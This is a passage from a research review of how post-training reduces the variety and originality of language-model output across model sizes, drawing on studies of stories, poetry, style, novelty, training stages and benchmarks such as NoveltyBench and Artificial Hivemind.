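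The alignment tax, which is positive when alignment widens the PMI gap, falls from 0.19 to 0.10 between the smallest and largest OLMo 2 models and from 0.38 to 0.03 in OLMo 3. In Gemma 3 it rises from −0.10 to 0.15, so alignment slightly narrows the gap in the smaller model and slightly widens it in the larger one. The tax rises because the larger base model comes closer to the authors than the smaller one does, while the aligned models show no significant change with size.

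**Conditional PMI (CPMI)** focuses on tokens the model gave less than about a 14% chance, on the theory that these are the points where a story could go several ways. It takes the sentence's average surprise and subtracts the surprise those tokens would have caused without the story. By this measure, the OLMo 3 tax grows from 0.04 to 0.47 as the models get larger, and the workshop stories show the same jump. Sui concludes that post-training at 32 billion parameters moves the gap to the points where a story could go several ways.

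That reading is possible, but the measure is hard to interpret. Authors' sentences contain more improbable tokens, so the formula subtracts more from their score whether or not they use the story differently. The aligned 7-billion-parameter model is also from OLMo 3, while the 32-billion-parameter one is from the later OLMo 3.1, so a change in the training recipe may explain part of the jump, as well as part of the fall in OLMo 3's other taxes.

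### Whether more surprise means better writing

Sui found only a weak positive correlation between how surprising a passage was and its quality, as scored by a reward model trained on experts' preferences in creative writing. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the average rank correlation was 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for model text. On the *New Yorker* stories, the correlation for human text was 0.02, and it wasn't statistically significant for any of the 28 models.

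Sui argues that the consistent direction of the correlations matters more than their strength, since plot, character and voice also shape quality, and that the magazine's stories may already be near the best level of surprise. Both points are reasonable, but a correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation in rank, so a fall in surprise is a poor guide to how much worse a model's stories have become. In about a third of the tests on human text, quality peaked at a high level of surprise and then declined, although accounting for this curve explained less than 1% more of the variation.

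West and Potts held a poetry contest between three 70-billion-parameter models: the Llama 3.1 base model, Meta's assistant and the full Tülu 3 model. Each wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, paid human raters compared pairs of poems from a set of 15, five per model, with separate groups of comparisons for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. A statistical model ranked the poems based on these choices, and the top poem won.

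| Model | Wins for originality | Wins for pleasantness | Wins for preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu, full recipe | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant one. Preference correlated with pleasantness (average rank correlation 0.34) and had almost no correlation with originality (−0.08). The base model's poems were the least preferred overall, though one of them won a contest.

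The sample is very small, with 60 poems and 720 comparisons, so each poem appeared in about eight comparisons per contest. If the three models were equally original, a given model would win all four topics by chance about once in 81 tries. The rules also favor a model whose poems vary widely in quality, because only the best of five poems counts, and West and Potts discarded poems of the wrong length before the contest began. They defend judging by the best poem on the grounds that people usually judge art that way. A user who asks for one poem and keeps it would do better with an aligned model, at least by these raters' tastes.

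The correlations may matter more than the contest's winners. If ordinary raters don't reward originality, a better reward model can't remove that bias either. This is a reason to expect alignment to still harm creative writing in large models, although a contest at one model size can't show whether it does.

### Grammar and vocabulary at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters

A model's style can narrow even when its sentences stay unpredictable, because it may use different words in the same few constructions. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, tested the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters on 12,000 English texts, from academic articles to television scripts. They gave each model roughly the first 500 words of a text and asked for 500 more in the same style. They used 66 features of grammar and rhetoric to compare each continuation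 with what the human author had written next. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts remained.

The base models used most features about as often as people did. The aligned models, which included OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, wrote dense prose full of nouns. They used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") two to five times as often as people did, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "consumption", 1.5 to 2 times as often. They did this even when the text they had to continue was informal speech.

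Model size made little difference. Reinhart and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter models generally departed from human usage in the same ways as the 8-billion-parameter ones. They also trained a classifier to use the 66 features to identify which of seven sources (six models and the human authors) had produced a text. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. In most of its mistakes, it confused the two sizes of one kind of model, such as the two aligned Llamas, so post-training changes style much more noticeably than a ninefold increase in size does.

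Vocabulary follows the same pattern. The smaller aligned Llama used "palpable" 48 times as often as people did, and the larger one 47 times as often. The ratio for "camaraderie" was 23 in the smaller model and 24 in the larger, though the ratio for "unease" fell from 101 to 63. None of these words is among the ten that either base model overused most. Those lists are mostly names and oddities, such as "Deborah", which topped one list mainly because a single text repeated it 308 times. Since the base models barely overuse these words at either size, alignment increases the use of "palpable" and "camaraderie" by about as much in the larger model as in the smaller one.

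There is less evidence at 405 billion parameters. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) tested 16 models, including the base and aligned versions of the largest Llama 3.1. They also had models continue human texts, but combined the grammatical features into six broad dimensions, such as how narrative a text is or how much it relies on the reader knowing the situation. Because human authors' style also shifts within a text, they compared each model's shift with the normal difference between the two halves of a human text.

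Most models moved toward informational prose and spelled out what they referred to more often, but they imitated narrative style fairly well. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes the texts behind the benchmark, reports that base models generally did better than aligned ones. That suggests aligned models still have a stylistic disadvantage at very large sizes. But the benchmark has few true base models and no smaller Llama, so it can't extend the comparison between 8 and 70 billion parameters. The aligned models also needed an instruction to continue the text for at least 5,000 words, which could itself have affected their style.

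*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) found a similar narrowing in news writing. The study used a detailed computer grammar of English to count the constructions and word types in opening paragraphs that models wrote for *New York Times* headlines. Newer aligned models, most with 14 to 72 billion parameters, had less varied grammar and vocabulary than base models from 2023 with 7 to 65 billion. The newspaper's own writing hardly changed. Readers may not miss some of the lost variety, because the newer models avoided names, dates and measurements, which an invented news story is likely to get wrong. The two groups also differ in pretraining and prompts, so the study shows a change between generations of models but can't measure how much of it alignment caused.

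### How aligned models can be more novel and less varied

By contrast, several studies that define novelty as distance from the training text find that aligned models are more novel than their base models. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) searched the entire pretraining data of two small model families, SmolLM and SmolLM2, for the passages closest in meaning to each answer. They divided the similarity by that of comparable reference texts, usually written by people, so a score of 1 means as close to the training data as the reference, and a lower score means more novel. On mathematics problems, factual questions and rewriting tasks, the aligned SmolLM2 models scored lower than their base models. The effect was weaker in the older SmolLM models.

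Davydov and colleagues kept only answers they counted as correct, because nonsense can also be novel. One of their examples shows how hard it is to judge correctness. When asked what happens if someone swallows gum, the base model answered that it isn't harmful and scored 4.88. The aligned model warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51, although the reference answer says the gum will pass through. Their search also covered only the pretraining data, so an aligned model that repeated its post-training examples could appear novel.

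Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, closed that gap by including post-training data in their search. They measured the share of word sequences in the output of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo that appear nowhere in its training text. After post-training, this share rose for five-word sequences from 37% to 42% in stories, from 41% to 71% in lines of poetry, and from 52% to 56% in puzzles about using everyday objects. GPT-4o also rated the aligned model's answers higher on all three tasks.

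Novelty in this sense compares an answer with existing text, while variety compares it with the model's other answers, so one can rise as the other falls. Suppose a base model answers 100 requests for a poem by copying 100 different poems from the web. The answers are all different, but none is new. If the aligned model writes one new poem and repeats it 100 times, its answers are novel but have no variety. Real models are far from either extreme, but the phrase "palpable camaraderie" could easily be rare in the training data and common in the output.

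The choice of comparison text matters as well. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, measured how much of a text someone could piece together from snippets in a collection of 900 million web documents. On their measure, RLHF made models 30.1% less original on average. The loss was smaller when they also counted close paraphrases as matches, which suggests RLHF pushes models toward stock phrases more than toward stock ideas. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest they found the opposite because they searched OLMo's own training data instead of a general web collection. They didn't test this, and the two studies also used different models and writing tasks.

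These studies don't establish how novelty changes with model size. Lu and colleagues found no consistent trend among aligned models of different sizes, but they didn't report results for the matching base models. Padmakumar and colleagues tested only one base-aligned pair. Davydov and colleagues tested SmolLM2 pairs at 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters and found that the smaller models produced more novel text. They say that in much larger models, memorization could outweigh the novelty that alignment adds, and they propose running the same search on OLMo, whose training data is public.

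## Training experiments that locate where variety is lost

Most of the size comparisons so far use released models, so they mix the effect of size with the effect of any differences in training recipe. Another kind of experiment keeps the size fixed and measures one model after each stage of post-training. This shows which stage removes variety and how much the recipe alone can change the result, though it can't reveal a trend with size.

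Early experiments traced the loss of variety to different stages of training. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarize Reddit posts, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sixteen summaries of the same post varied much less after RLHF than after SFT alone, although the RLHF model did better on news articles, which were absent from its training. They compared RLHF with SFT but not with the base model, so their result covers only the variety lost in the reward stage. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, distinguished variety in the prediction of each token from variety in whole answers, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.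 Other researchers identified direct preference optimization (DPO) as the main cause in story writing, and SFT in reasoning.

### One base model and three training paths

These findings may differ because the training data differed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after every stage. Three training paths start from its base model:

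- The Think path begins with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoned answers from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) follow.
- The Instruct path has the same three stages, but its SFT answers come from more sources and contain no written reasoning.
- The RL-Zero path applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. It has six versions, which differ in what the training rewards and how long it lasts.

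Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and stories. They removed any written reasoning and compared only the final answers. Their main measure represents each answer's meaning as an embedding and averages the distance between pairs of answers. A score of 0 means that all the answers have the same meaning, and 1 means that they are unrelated. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remains after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

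| Path | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

SFT removes 62% of the base model's variety on the Think path and 38% on the Instruct path. DPO then removes another 4 percentage points on the Think path and 23 on the Instruct path, so a researcher could blame either SFT or DPO depending on which path they studied. DPO probably removes less on the Think path because SFT on answers from two similar teachers leaves it little to remove.

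The Instruct path, however, starts its SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model. That checkpoint had only 38% of the base model's variety left, and a second round of SFT, on answers from more sources, raised this to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the increase to the broader data. This may be their most useful result, because it shows that SFT can add variety as well as remove it.

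The 93% for RL-Zero is only limited evidence that reward training can be harmless. None of these reinforcement learning stages used a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but most of the RL-Zero models still learned little, and a model that has barely changed will naturally keep its variety. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, the six were right on 50% to 61% of first attempts, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for the finished Instruct model and 93% for the finished Think model. Better evidence comes from a version with longer training on code. Its share of correct programs on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 18% to 66%, yet its stories remained as varied as the base model's, so reward training on one skill needn't narrow everything else.

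Reinforcement learning can still reduce variety in the skill it rewards. On GSM8K, the reinforcement learning stage of the Instruct path removed 37% of the base model's variety. This fits the prediction that reward training strengthens whichever right answer is already most common.

Sampling settings affect variety less than training does. Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of 0.6, although Olmo's developers recommend 1 for the base model. At the recommended settings, the base model's average variety is 0.37 instead of 0.32, so the comparison slightly understates the loss relative to a base model used as intended.

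They also had the Think models answer without reasoning first. On most tasks the answers stayed about as similar as before, and they conclude that the narrowing is in the model's parameters, not in the format of its output. They report no recovery of variety on any task, but in their figures the variety of Reddit post summaries doubles from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The quality of these summaries falls, with a judge model preferring them to a reference 12.5% of the time, down from 38%. So the format does affect variety on some tasks, though the regained variety may be of little use.

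### Different words for the same story

On open-ended tasks, post-training often makes the wording more varied but the meaning less varied. For stories, variety of meaning falls from 0.54 to 0.20 in the finished Think model, while variety of wording rises from 0.23 to 0.80. The wording score depends on how many different sequences of one to five words appear across the 16 answers.

Both can happen at once because the measures detect different kinds of variety. Suppose a model writes 16 stories about a lonely lighthouse keeper who finds a message in a bottle. If it describes the sea, the keeper and the bottle in new words each time, the stories share few phrases, but their embeddings are close together because the plot is always the same.

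Part of the rise in variety of wording may come from less repetition within each story. The measure pools the text of all 16 answers, so a story that repeats its own sentences lowers the score, and base models are prone to such repetition at low temperatures. An aligned model that stops repeating itself within a story would score higher even if its stories were no more different from one another. The rise also doesn't appear on every task, since both wording and meaning become less varied on GSM8K and on one of the sets of news summaries.

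### How much of the lost variety was mistakes

Much of a base model's variety could consist of errors that nobody would miss. Karouzos and colleagues tested this objection on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring variety twice, once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones. If *D* is the variety, the share of the loss that is real narrowing is

$$\text{share} = \frac{D^{\text{correct}}_{\text{base}} - D^{\text{correct}}_{\text{aligned}}}{D^{\text{all}}_{\text{base}} - D^{\text{all}}_{\text{aligned}}}$$

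and removed errors account for the rest. The table applies this formula to the published averages for the finished Instruct model. IFEval tests whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit, and MBPP consists of short programming problems.

| Task | Answers correct, base → aligned | Variety, all answers | Variety, correct answers | Real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 45% → 82% | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
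| Algebra | 48% → 71% | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 52% → 80% | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 19% → 38% | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 23% → 43% | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 18% → 81% | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On IFEval, variety falls from the base model to the aligned model by 0.195 among all answers and by 0.178 among correct ones, so most of the lost variety was in acceptable answers. On HumanEval, it falls by 0.318 among all answers but by only 0.032 among correct ones, so about nine tenths of the lost variety came from programs that didn't work.

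The paper's text gives somewhat different shares, 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. The 38% matches the share of removed errors on MBPP, so the paper seems to have swapped the two parts for that task.

Comparing the structure of correct programs, instead of the meaning of their text, also supports the contrast between the two programming tests. On HumanEval, the average difference in structure is 0.59 for both the base and the Instruct model, but on MBPP it falls from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for the Instruct model.

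The 10% for HumanEval may be too low. Each model's figure for correct answers covers only the problems it solved at least twice in 16 tries. For a base model that is right 18% of the time, those are probably the easiest problems, which leave little room for different solutions. The comparison therefore leaves out the base model's variety on harder problems. The same bias could affect the other tasks, though less where the base model is right about half the time.

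When a program picks the most common of 16 answers, varied mistakes do less harm than a repeated one, which can become the most common answer. On GSM8K, voting raises the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% but adds only 0.4 points for the finished Think model, which already has little room to improve. An RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning are easier to compare, because both get about 49% of algebra answers right on the first attempt. Voting adds 15 points for the RL-Zero model and 7 for the Think model. The Think model's correct answers are also about half as varied, but voting counts only final answers, so its smaller gain probably comes from repeating the same wrong ones.

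Losing variety may not hurt someone who can check every answer. Given 16 attempts at each problem, the Instruct model solves slightly more GSM8K problems at least once than its base model does, and clearly more algebra and geometry problems. On TruthfulQA, however, the base model gives at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 28.5% of questions, against 19.6% for the Instruct model and 19.3% for the Think model. Both models' accuracy on a single try is less than two points below the base model's 10%, so they have mainly lost correct answers that the base model gave occasionally.

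### Better stories, but fewer of them

Stories have no correct answer, so this split can't separate good variety from bad. Karouzos and colleagues instead compared the number of distinct stories with their quality. They measured variety with the Vendi score, an effective number of different answers. For 16 samples, it ranges from 1 if all are alike to 16 if all are unrelated.

| Model | Effective number of stories | Wins against the base model |
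|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.9 | |
| Instruct, SFT only | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, finished | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Think, finished | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero, six versions | 6.7 to 7.0 | 49% to 55% |

Post-training removed more than 60% of the distinct stories, yet GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred the finished models' stories in over 97% of comparisons. On the Instruct path, SFT alone accounted for most of both effects. The later stages added about four percentage points to the win rate and lowered the number of distinct stories by another 0.6.

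The judge compared one story from each model at a time, so it could not detect repetition. The aligned model is probably the better choice for someone who wants a single story, but 16 of its stories are equivalent to only two or three different ones. A language model's judgments are also weak evidence about the quality of fiction, but a win rate this high suggests that many of the 7-billion-parameter base model's stories are bad, and losing those does no harm. Overall preference was much closer in West and Potts's poetry contest, where the base model was ten times larger and the judges were people.

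### Fine-tuning can add variety as well as remove it

The partial recovery on the Instruct path suggests that SFT copies the variety of its data, whether that is greater or smaller than the model's own. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests this idea directly by comparing models with the people whose answers they learn from. It measures how often two answers to the same prompt coincide. For answers with probabilities *p*, the chance of a collision is the sum of their squares, and the collision ratio is

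$$R = \frac{\sum_y p_{\text{model}}(y)^2}{\sum_y p_{\text{target}}(y)^2}$$

A ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than the target, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied. If people split evenly between two answers and the model splits 90 to 10, the ratio is 0.82/0.50, or 1.64. If people split 80 to 20 and the model splits evenly, the ratio is 0.50/0.68, or 0.74.

The study found the same extremes on programming problems, where it measured the similarity of program structures instead of exact matches. Before the new training, four small aligned models from the Gemma and Qwen families had ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one produced more varied programs than people did. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved the ratios toward 1 from both directions.

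The paper's theory explains why this should happen with enough data. The gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the target to the model. If that divergence falls to 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. With too little data, random error tends to push a model toward collapse. For example, if the target is an even split and separate training runs end at 60 to 40 or 40 to 60, the runs are right on average, but each has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. But the model's starting point can outweigh this effect and leave the model too varied.

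This makes SFT roughly neutral, but not post-training as a whole. Assistants usually learn from polished answers by a few models or a small group of writers, and a model that matches such data perfectly will be narrow. The theorem also doesn't cover DPO or RLHF, whose ideal result can be narrow no matter how much data a developer collects. A ratio of 1 only shows that a model matches its target, so the model could still have lost variety compared with its base model.

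*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that base models' continuations are already less varied than the text they trained on, so a model that lost no variety during alignment would still be less varied than its sources. The gap is present in Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters, and in the older Pythia family it persists at 2.8 and 6.9 billion.

### One recipe at several sizes

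At 7 billion parameters, SFT preserved 38% of the base model's variety with one dataset and 62% with another. This 24-point gap is at least as large as many differences that researchers have attributed to model size. For instance, when Yang and colleagues tested OLMo 2 on story writing, the total loss in branching factor was 14 to 23 points smaller at 13 billion parameters than at 7 billion. The comparison is rough because the measures differ, but a change in SFT data could plausibly produce or hide a trend that large.

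The two finished assistants are much closer on average, at 38% and 34%, but they still differ by up to 17 points on individual tasks. The Instruct model keeps more variety on some tasks, such as GSM8K, and the Think model keeps more on others, such as geometry. Both recipes come from the same developer and share their first SFT stage, so unrelated recipes may differ more.

The best way around the problem is to train models of several sizes on the same post-training data. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) did this for SFT in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They trained three base models from scratch, fine-tuned each for one pass through the Tülu 3 SFT data, and then sampled stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model labeled each story's genre, location, main character and five other attributes with one word each, and they measured variety as the average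 entropy of those labels.

| Size | Base model | After SFT | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 1.38 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 1.83 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 1.68 |

Springer and colleagues conclude that the loss worsens with scale. In this experiment the tax grows between the smallest and largest model, but it peaks at a middle size. Most of the growth comes from the base models, which become more varied with size, while the aligned models' scores stay almost flat. With one model per size and no error bars, a rise of 0.3 is weak evidence of a trend. The larger models also saw more pretraining text, and the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each size.

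Their comparison of released models covers a much wider range of sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in Qwen2.5 and from 1 to 70 billion in Llama 3. As size increases, the base models' stories become more varied and the aligned models' stories become less varied, so the gap between them grows. Asking for several different stories in one answer raised variety but did not close the gap. With that prompt, though, the variety of the aligned Llama models' stories stayed roughly level across sizes. The aligned models are finished assistants whose training may differ by size, so differences in training could explain these trends.

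This result may be compatible with Sui's finding that the tax shrank with size in three model families, because the two studies measured different things. Sui measured how predictable a model's next sentence is in the middle of a human story, while Springer and colleagues measured choices of setting, character and genre at the start of a new one. Variety in wording and variety in meaning can change in opposite directions, so larger aligned models may write less predictable sentences and still choose from fewer plots.

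Springer and colleagues also propose a reason why size would matter. Across sizes and training settings, the models that fitted the SFT data most closely wrote the least varied stories, and more SFT examples reduced variety further. Larger models fit their data better. In a controlled test, the team trained 2.5-billion-parameter models on about 200,000 stories with 5, 14 or 48 topics, and after ordinary SFT, the models trained on more varied data wrote more varied stories. If this is the mechanism, larger models reproduce their post-training examples more closely. The loss of variety would then grow with size if the examples were narrow, but could shrink if they were varied enough.

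There is less evidence about reward training. Kirk and colleagues also ran experiments on five sizes of OPT, an older and weaker model family, but these too measure only the change from SFT to RLHF, not the loss since the base model. No study seems to have applied one fixed recipe, including reward training, to models with tens of billions of parameters and reported the variety of each before and after. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) came close to having the data for such a study in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. At ByteDance, they trained models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters with the same RLHF pipeline and found that the entropy of the answers fell steadily during training, but they did not publish a comparison of the fall at the two sizes.

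## What deployed frontier assistants show

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the models most people use, and they probably include some of the largest. They are also the hardest to test for an alignment tax, because developers seldom release the base models or disclose the sizes. Without a base model for comparison, a test can show that a large assistant repeats itself, but not how much of the repetition came from post-training. A rare exception is GPT-4, for which OpenAI published calibration figures from before and after post-training.

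Such tests can still show whether the problems seen in open models have disappeared from commercial products. Some also include open models of known size, which makes it possible to see how the level of these problems changes as models grow.

### Counting distinct answers

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) gave 20 assistants each prompt ten times and counted the different answers. They wrote 100 of the prompts themselves, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Two answers count as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one.

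To apply this definition automatically, they labeled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them to predict the labels. A program then takes the ten answers in order and compares each with one member of every existing group. It adds the answer to the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The score is the number of groups.

The scores are rough, since the classifier agreed with the human labels on only 79% of the 100 remaining pairs according to the paper's main text, or 71% according to its appendix. False matches also lower high scores, because the program compares a truly new answer with every earlier group, and any comparison can wrongly match. If the classifier wrongly matched different answers 10% of the time, ten answers that were all different would form only about seven groups on average.

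The table shows the open models, whose sizes are public. The utility score also takes quality into account.

| Model | Size | Distinct answers in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| | 9 billion | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| | 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| | 3 billion | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 2.49 | 2.87 |
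| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |

Variety falls with size in Gemma 2, mostly between 2 and 9 billion parameters. In Llama it falls overall but rises twice, from 3 to 8 billion and from 70 to 405 billion. Both rises are between models from different releases, which may have had different post-training. Within a single release, the larger model's output is always less varied. The two Llama 3.1 models are the most useful pair because they differ fiftyfold in size. The count drops from 5.24 for the smaller model to 3.20 for the larger.

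The commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all scored below 3, and their order is less consistent. GPT-4o gave a slightly higher number of distinct answers than GPT-4o mini (2.88 and 2.65), but Gemini 2.0 Pro gave fewer than Gemini 2.0 Flash (2.25 and 2.81), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave fewer than Claude 3.5 Haiku (1.76 and 1.94). The cheaper model in each pair is presumably smaller, but the developers haven't published the sizes.

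### How much of the small models' variety is worth having

Some of the smallest models' variety consists of poor answers, and the utility score helps to estimate how much. It imagines a user who looks at one answer and then asks for another with probability *p*, which Zhang, Diddee and colleagues set at 0.8. For ten answers,

$$U = \frac{1-p}{1-p^{10}}\sum_{i=1}^{10} p^{\,i-1}\, n_i\, u_i$$

where *n* is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one, and *u* is its quality from 1 to 10, as scored by a reward model. Ten different perfect answers score 10. One perfect answer repeated ten times scores 2.24, so the 2.36 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is close to what a model would get for giving the same excellent answer every time.

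The two scores together put rough limits on the average quality of each new answer. New answers come mostly early in the sequence, where the weights are highest. The average is between about 3 and 4 out of 10 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, and between about 6 and 8 for the 405-billion-parameter model. The smallest Llama gives more than twice as many distinct answers as the largest, but they are much worse, and its utility is lower.

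By contrast, new answers from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model score about 6 to 7 on average, and this model has the highest utility of all 20. Utility falls as Gemma 2 models get larger, and it also falls from 3.76 in the smaller Llama 3.1 model to 3.39 in the larger one. Poor answers therefore explain the extreme variety of the smallest Llama, but larger assistants also seem to leave out answers that users would have wanted. These results all depend on quality scores from one reward model, and reward models have biases.

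The table doesn't include base models, so it can't show whether the alignment tax grows with size. Larger base models might also give fewer distinct answers, in which case post-training would not be the cause. But in the released models that Springer and colleagues tested, the larger base models wrote more varied stories. If larger base models also give more varied answers to NoveltyBench's prompts, the tax grows with size there too.

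It is also unclear how many distinct answers an assistant should give. Asked for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota in all five answers the paper prints, while eight of the researchers named eight different cars. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is between one model and a group of people, any one of whom would probably repeat the same recommendation if asked again. A consistent answer may even be better for a question about cars, but millions of people ask the same few assistants, so they would all get the same recommendation.

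Few scores are available for newer models. *G2* (2025), a paper on a method for generating more varied text, reports counts between 1.50 and 1.95 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and large open models, none of which are new. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) collects scores from many creativity benchmarks but has no NoveltyBench result for GPT-5.4 or its smaller versions. Developers and independent testers rate newer models on writing quality far more often than on variety.

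### How alike the answers are, within one assistant and between several

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar models' answers were by comparing their embeddings, where a similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. They took 100 open-ended requests from real users and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

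Responses from different companies' models also resembled one another, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, for example, reached 0.81, and when asked to describe a line of phone cases, both wrote phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". Switching assistants may therefore give users few new ideas. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data or synthetic text from other models as possible causes, but they leave the question open, and their study has no comparison that could separate the effects of alignment from those of pretraining.

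In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the work with 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked the models for metaphors about 12 topics and found that responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the original study. By this measure, newer assistants' responses are no more varied than those of 2025 assistants, although the two studies used different prompts.

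Schaeffer and colleagues dispute what the similarity figure means. Answers to the same request share a subject, a length and a tone, so they look alike even when their ideas differ. To test how much this matters, they picked out pairs of the original answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% or 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas.

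This objection is serious because it makes a similarity of 0.8 much less striking than a comparison with unrelated answers suggests, but it doesn't fully explain the results. In a setting that Jiang and colleagues chose to encourage variety, 61.2% of pairs from the same model exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. If every pair with the same idea exceeds 0.8, and 20% or 32% of pairs with different ideas do, then between 43% and 52% of all pairs must share an idea. A model that picked at random between two equally likely ideas would produce about the same figure. The estimate is crude, partly because the pairs with different ideas came from a mix of models, and answers by a single model may be more similar in style.

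The metaphors about time show the same concentration when measured without embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of their own 750 answers and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original study. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters, one of rivers and one of weavers, but weaving appeared in only 3.3% of those original answers. The answers therefore form one very large group and many small ones, rather than two main groups. Most of the small groups come from models that answered with a list of several metaphors. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics.

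Neither study compares the models with people. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and a crowd of human writers might overuse it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written a majority of them.

Jiang and colleagues also looked at the reward models that developers use in training. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that the reward models' scores matched human ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality. If a reward model gives clearly different scores to answers that people like equally, training will favor one of them for no good reason, and the optimum formula shows how a small difference in score can eliminate the other. But the drop in agreement is weaker evidence of this problem than it seems. When all the answers have nearly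 the same human rating, there is little real difference to measure, so the correlation would fall even for a good reward model.

### Fewer errors and better calibration are different things

Developers now publish a good deal about how often their models are wrong. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announces an update to ChatGPT's most-used model, reports that on questions in fields such as medicine and law, the model hallucinates 19.7% less often than earlier ones when it relies on its own knowledge and 26.8% less often when it can search the web. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the reductions were 9.6% without web search and 22.5% with it.

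None of these figures measures calibration. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence, while its successor is right 84% of the time and reports 99%. The successor makes a fifth fewer mistakes, but both models are overconfident by 15 points. Its users get fewer wrong answers but have no better way of spotting them.

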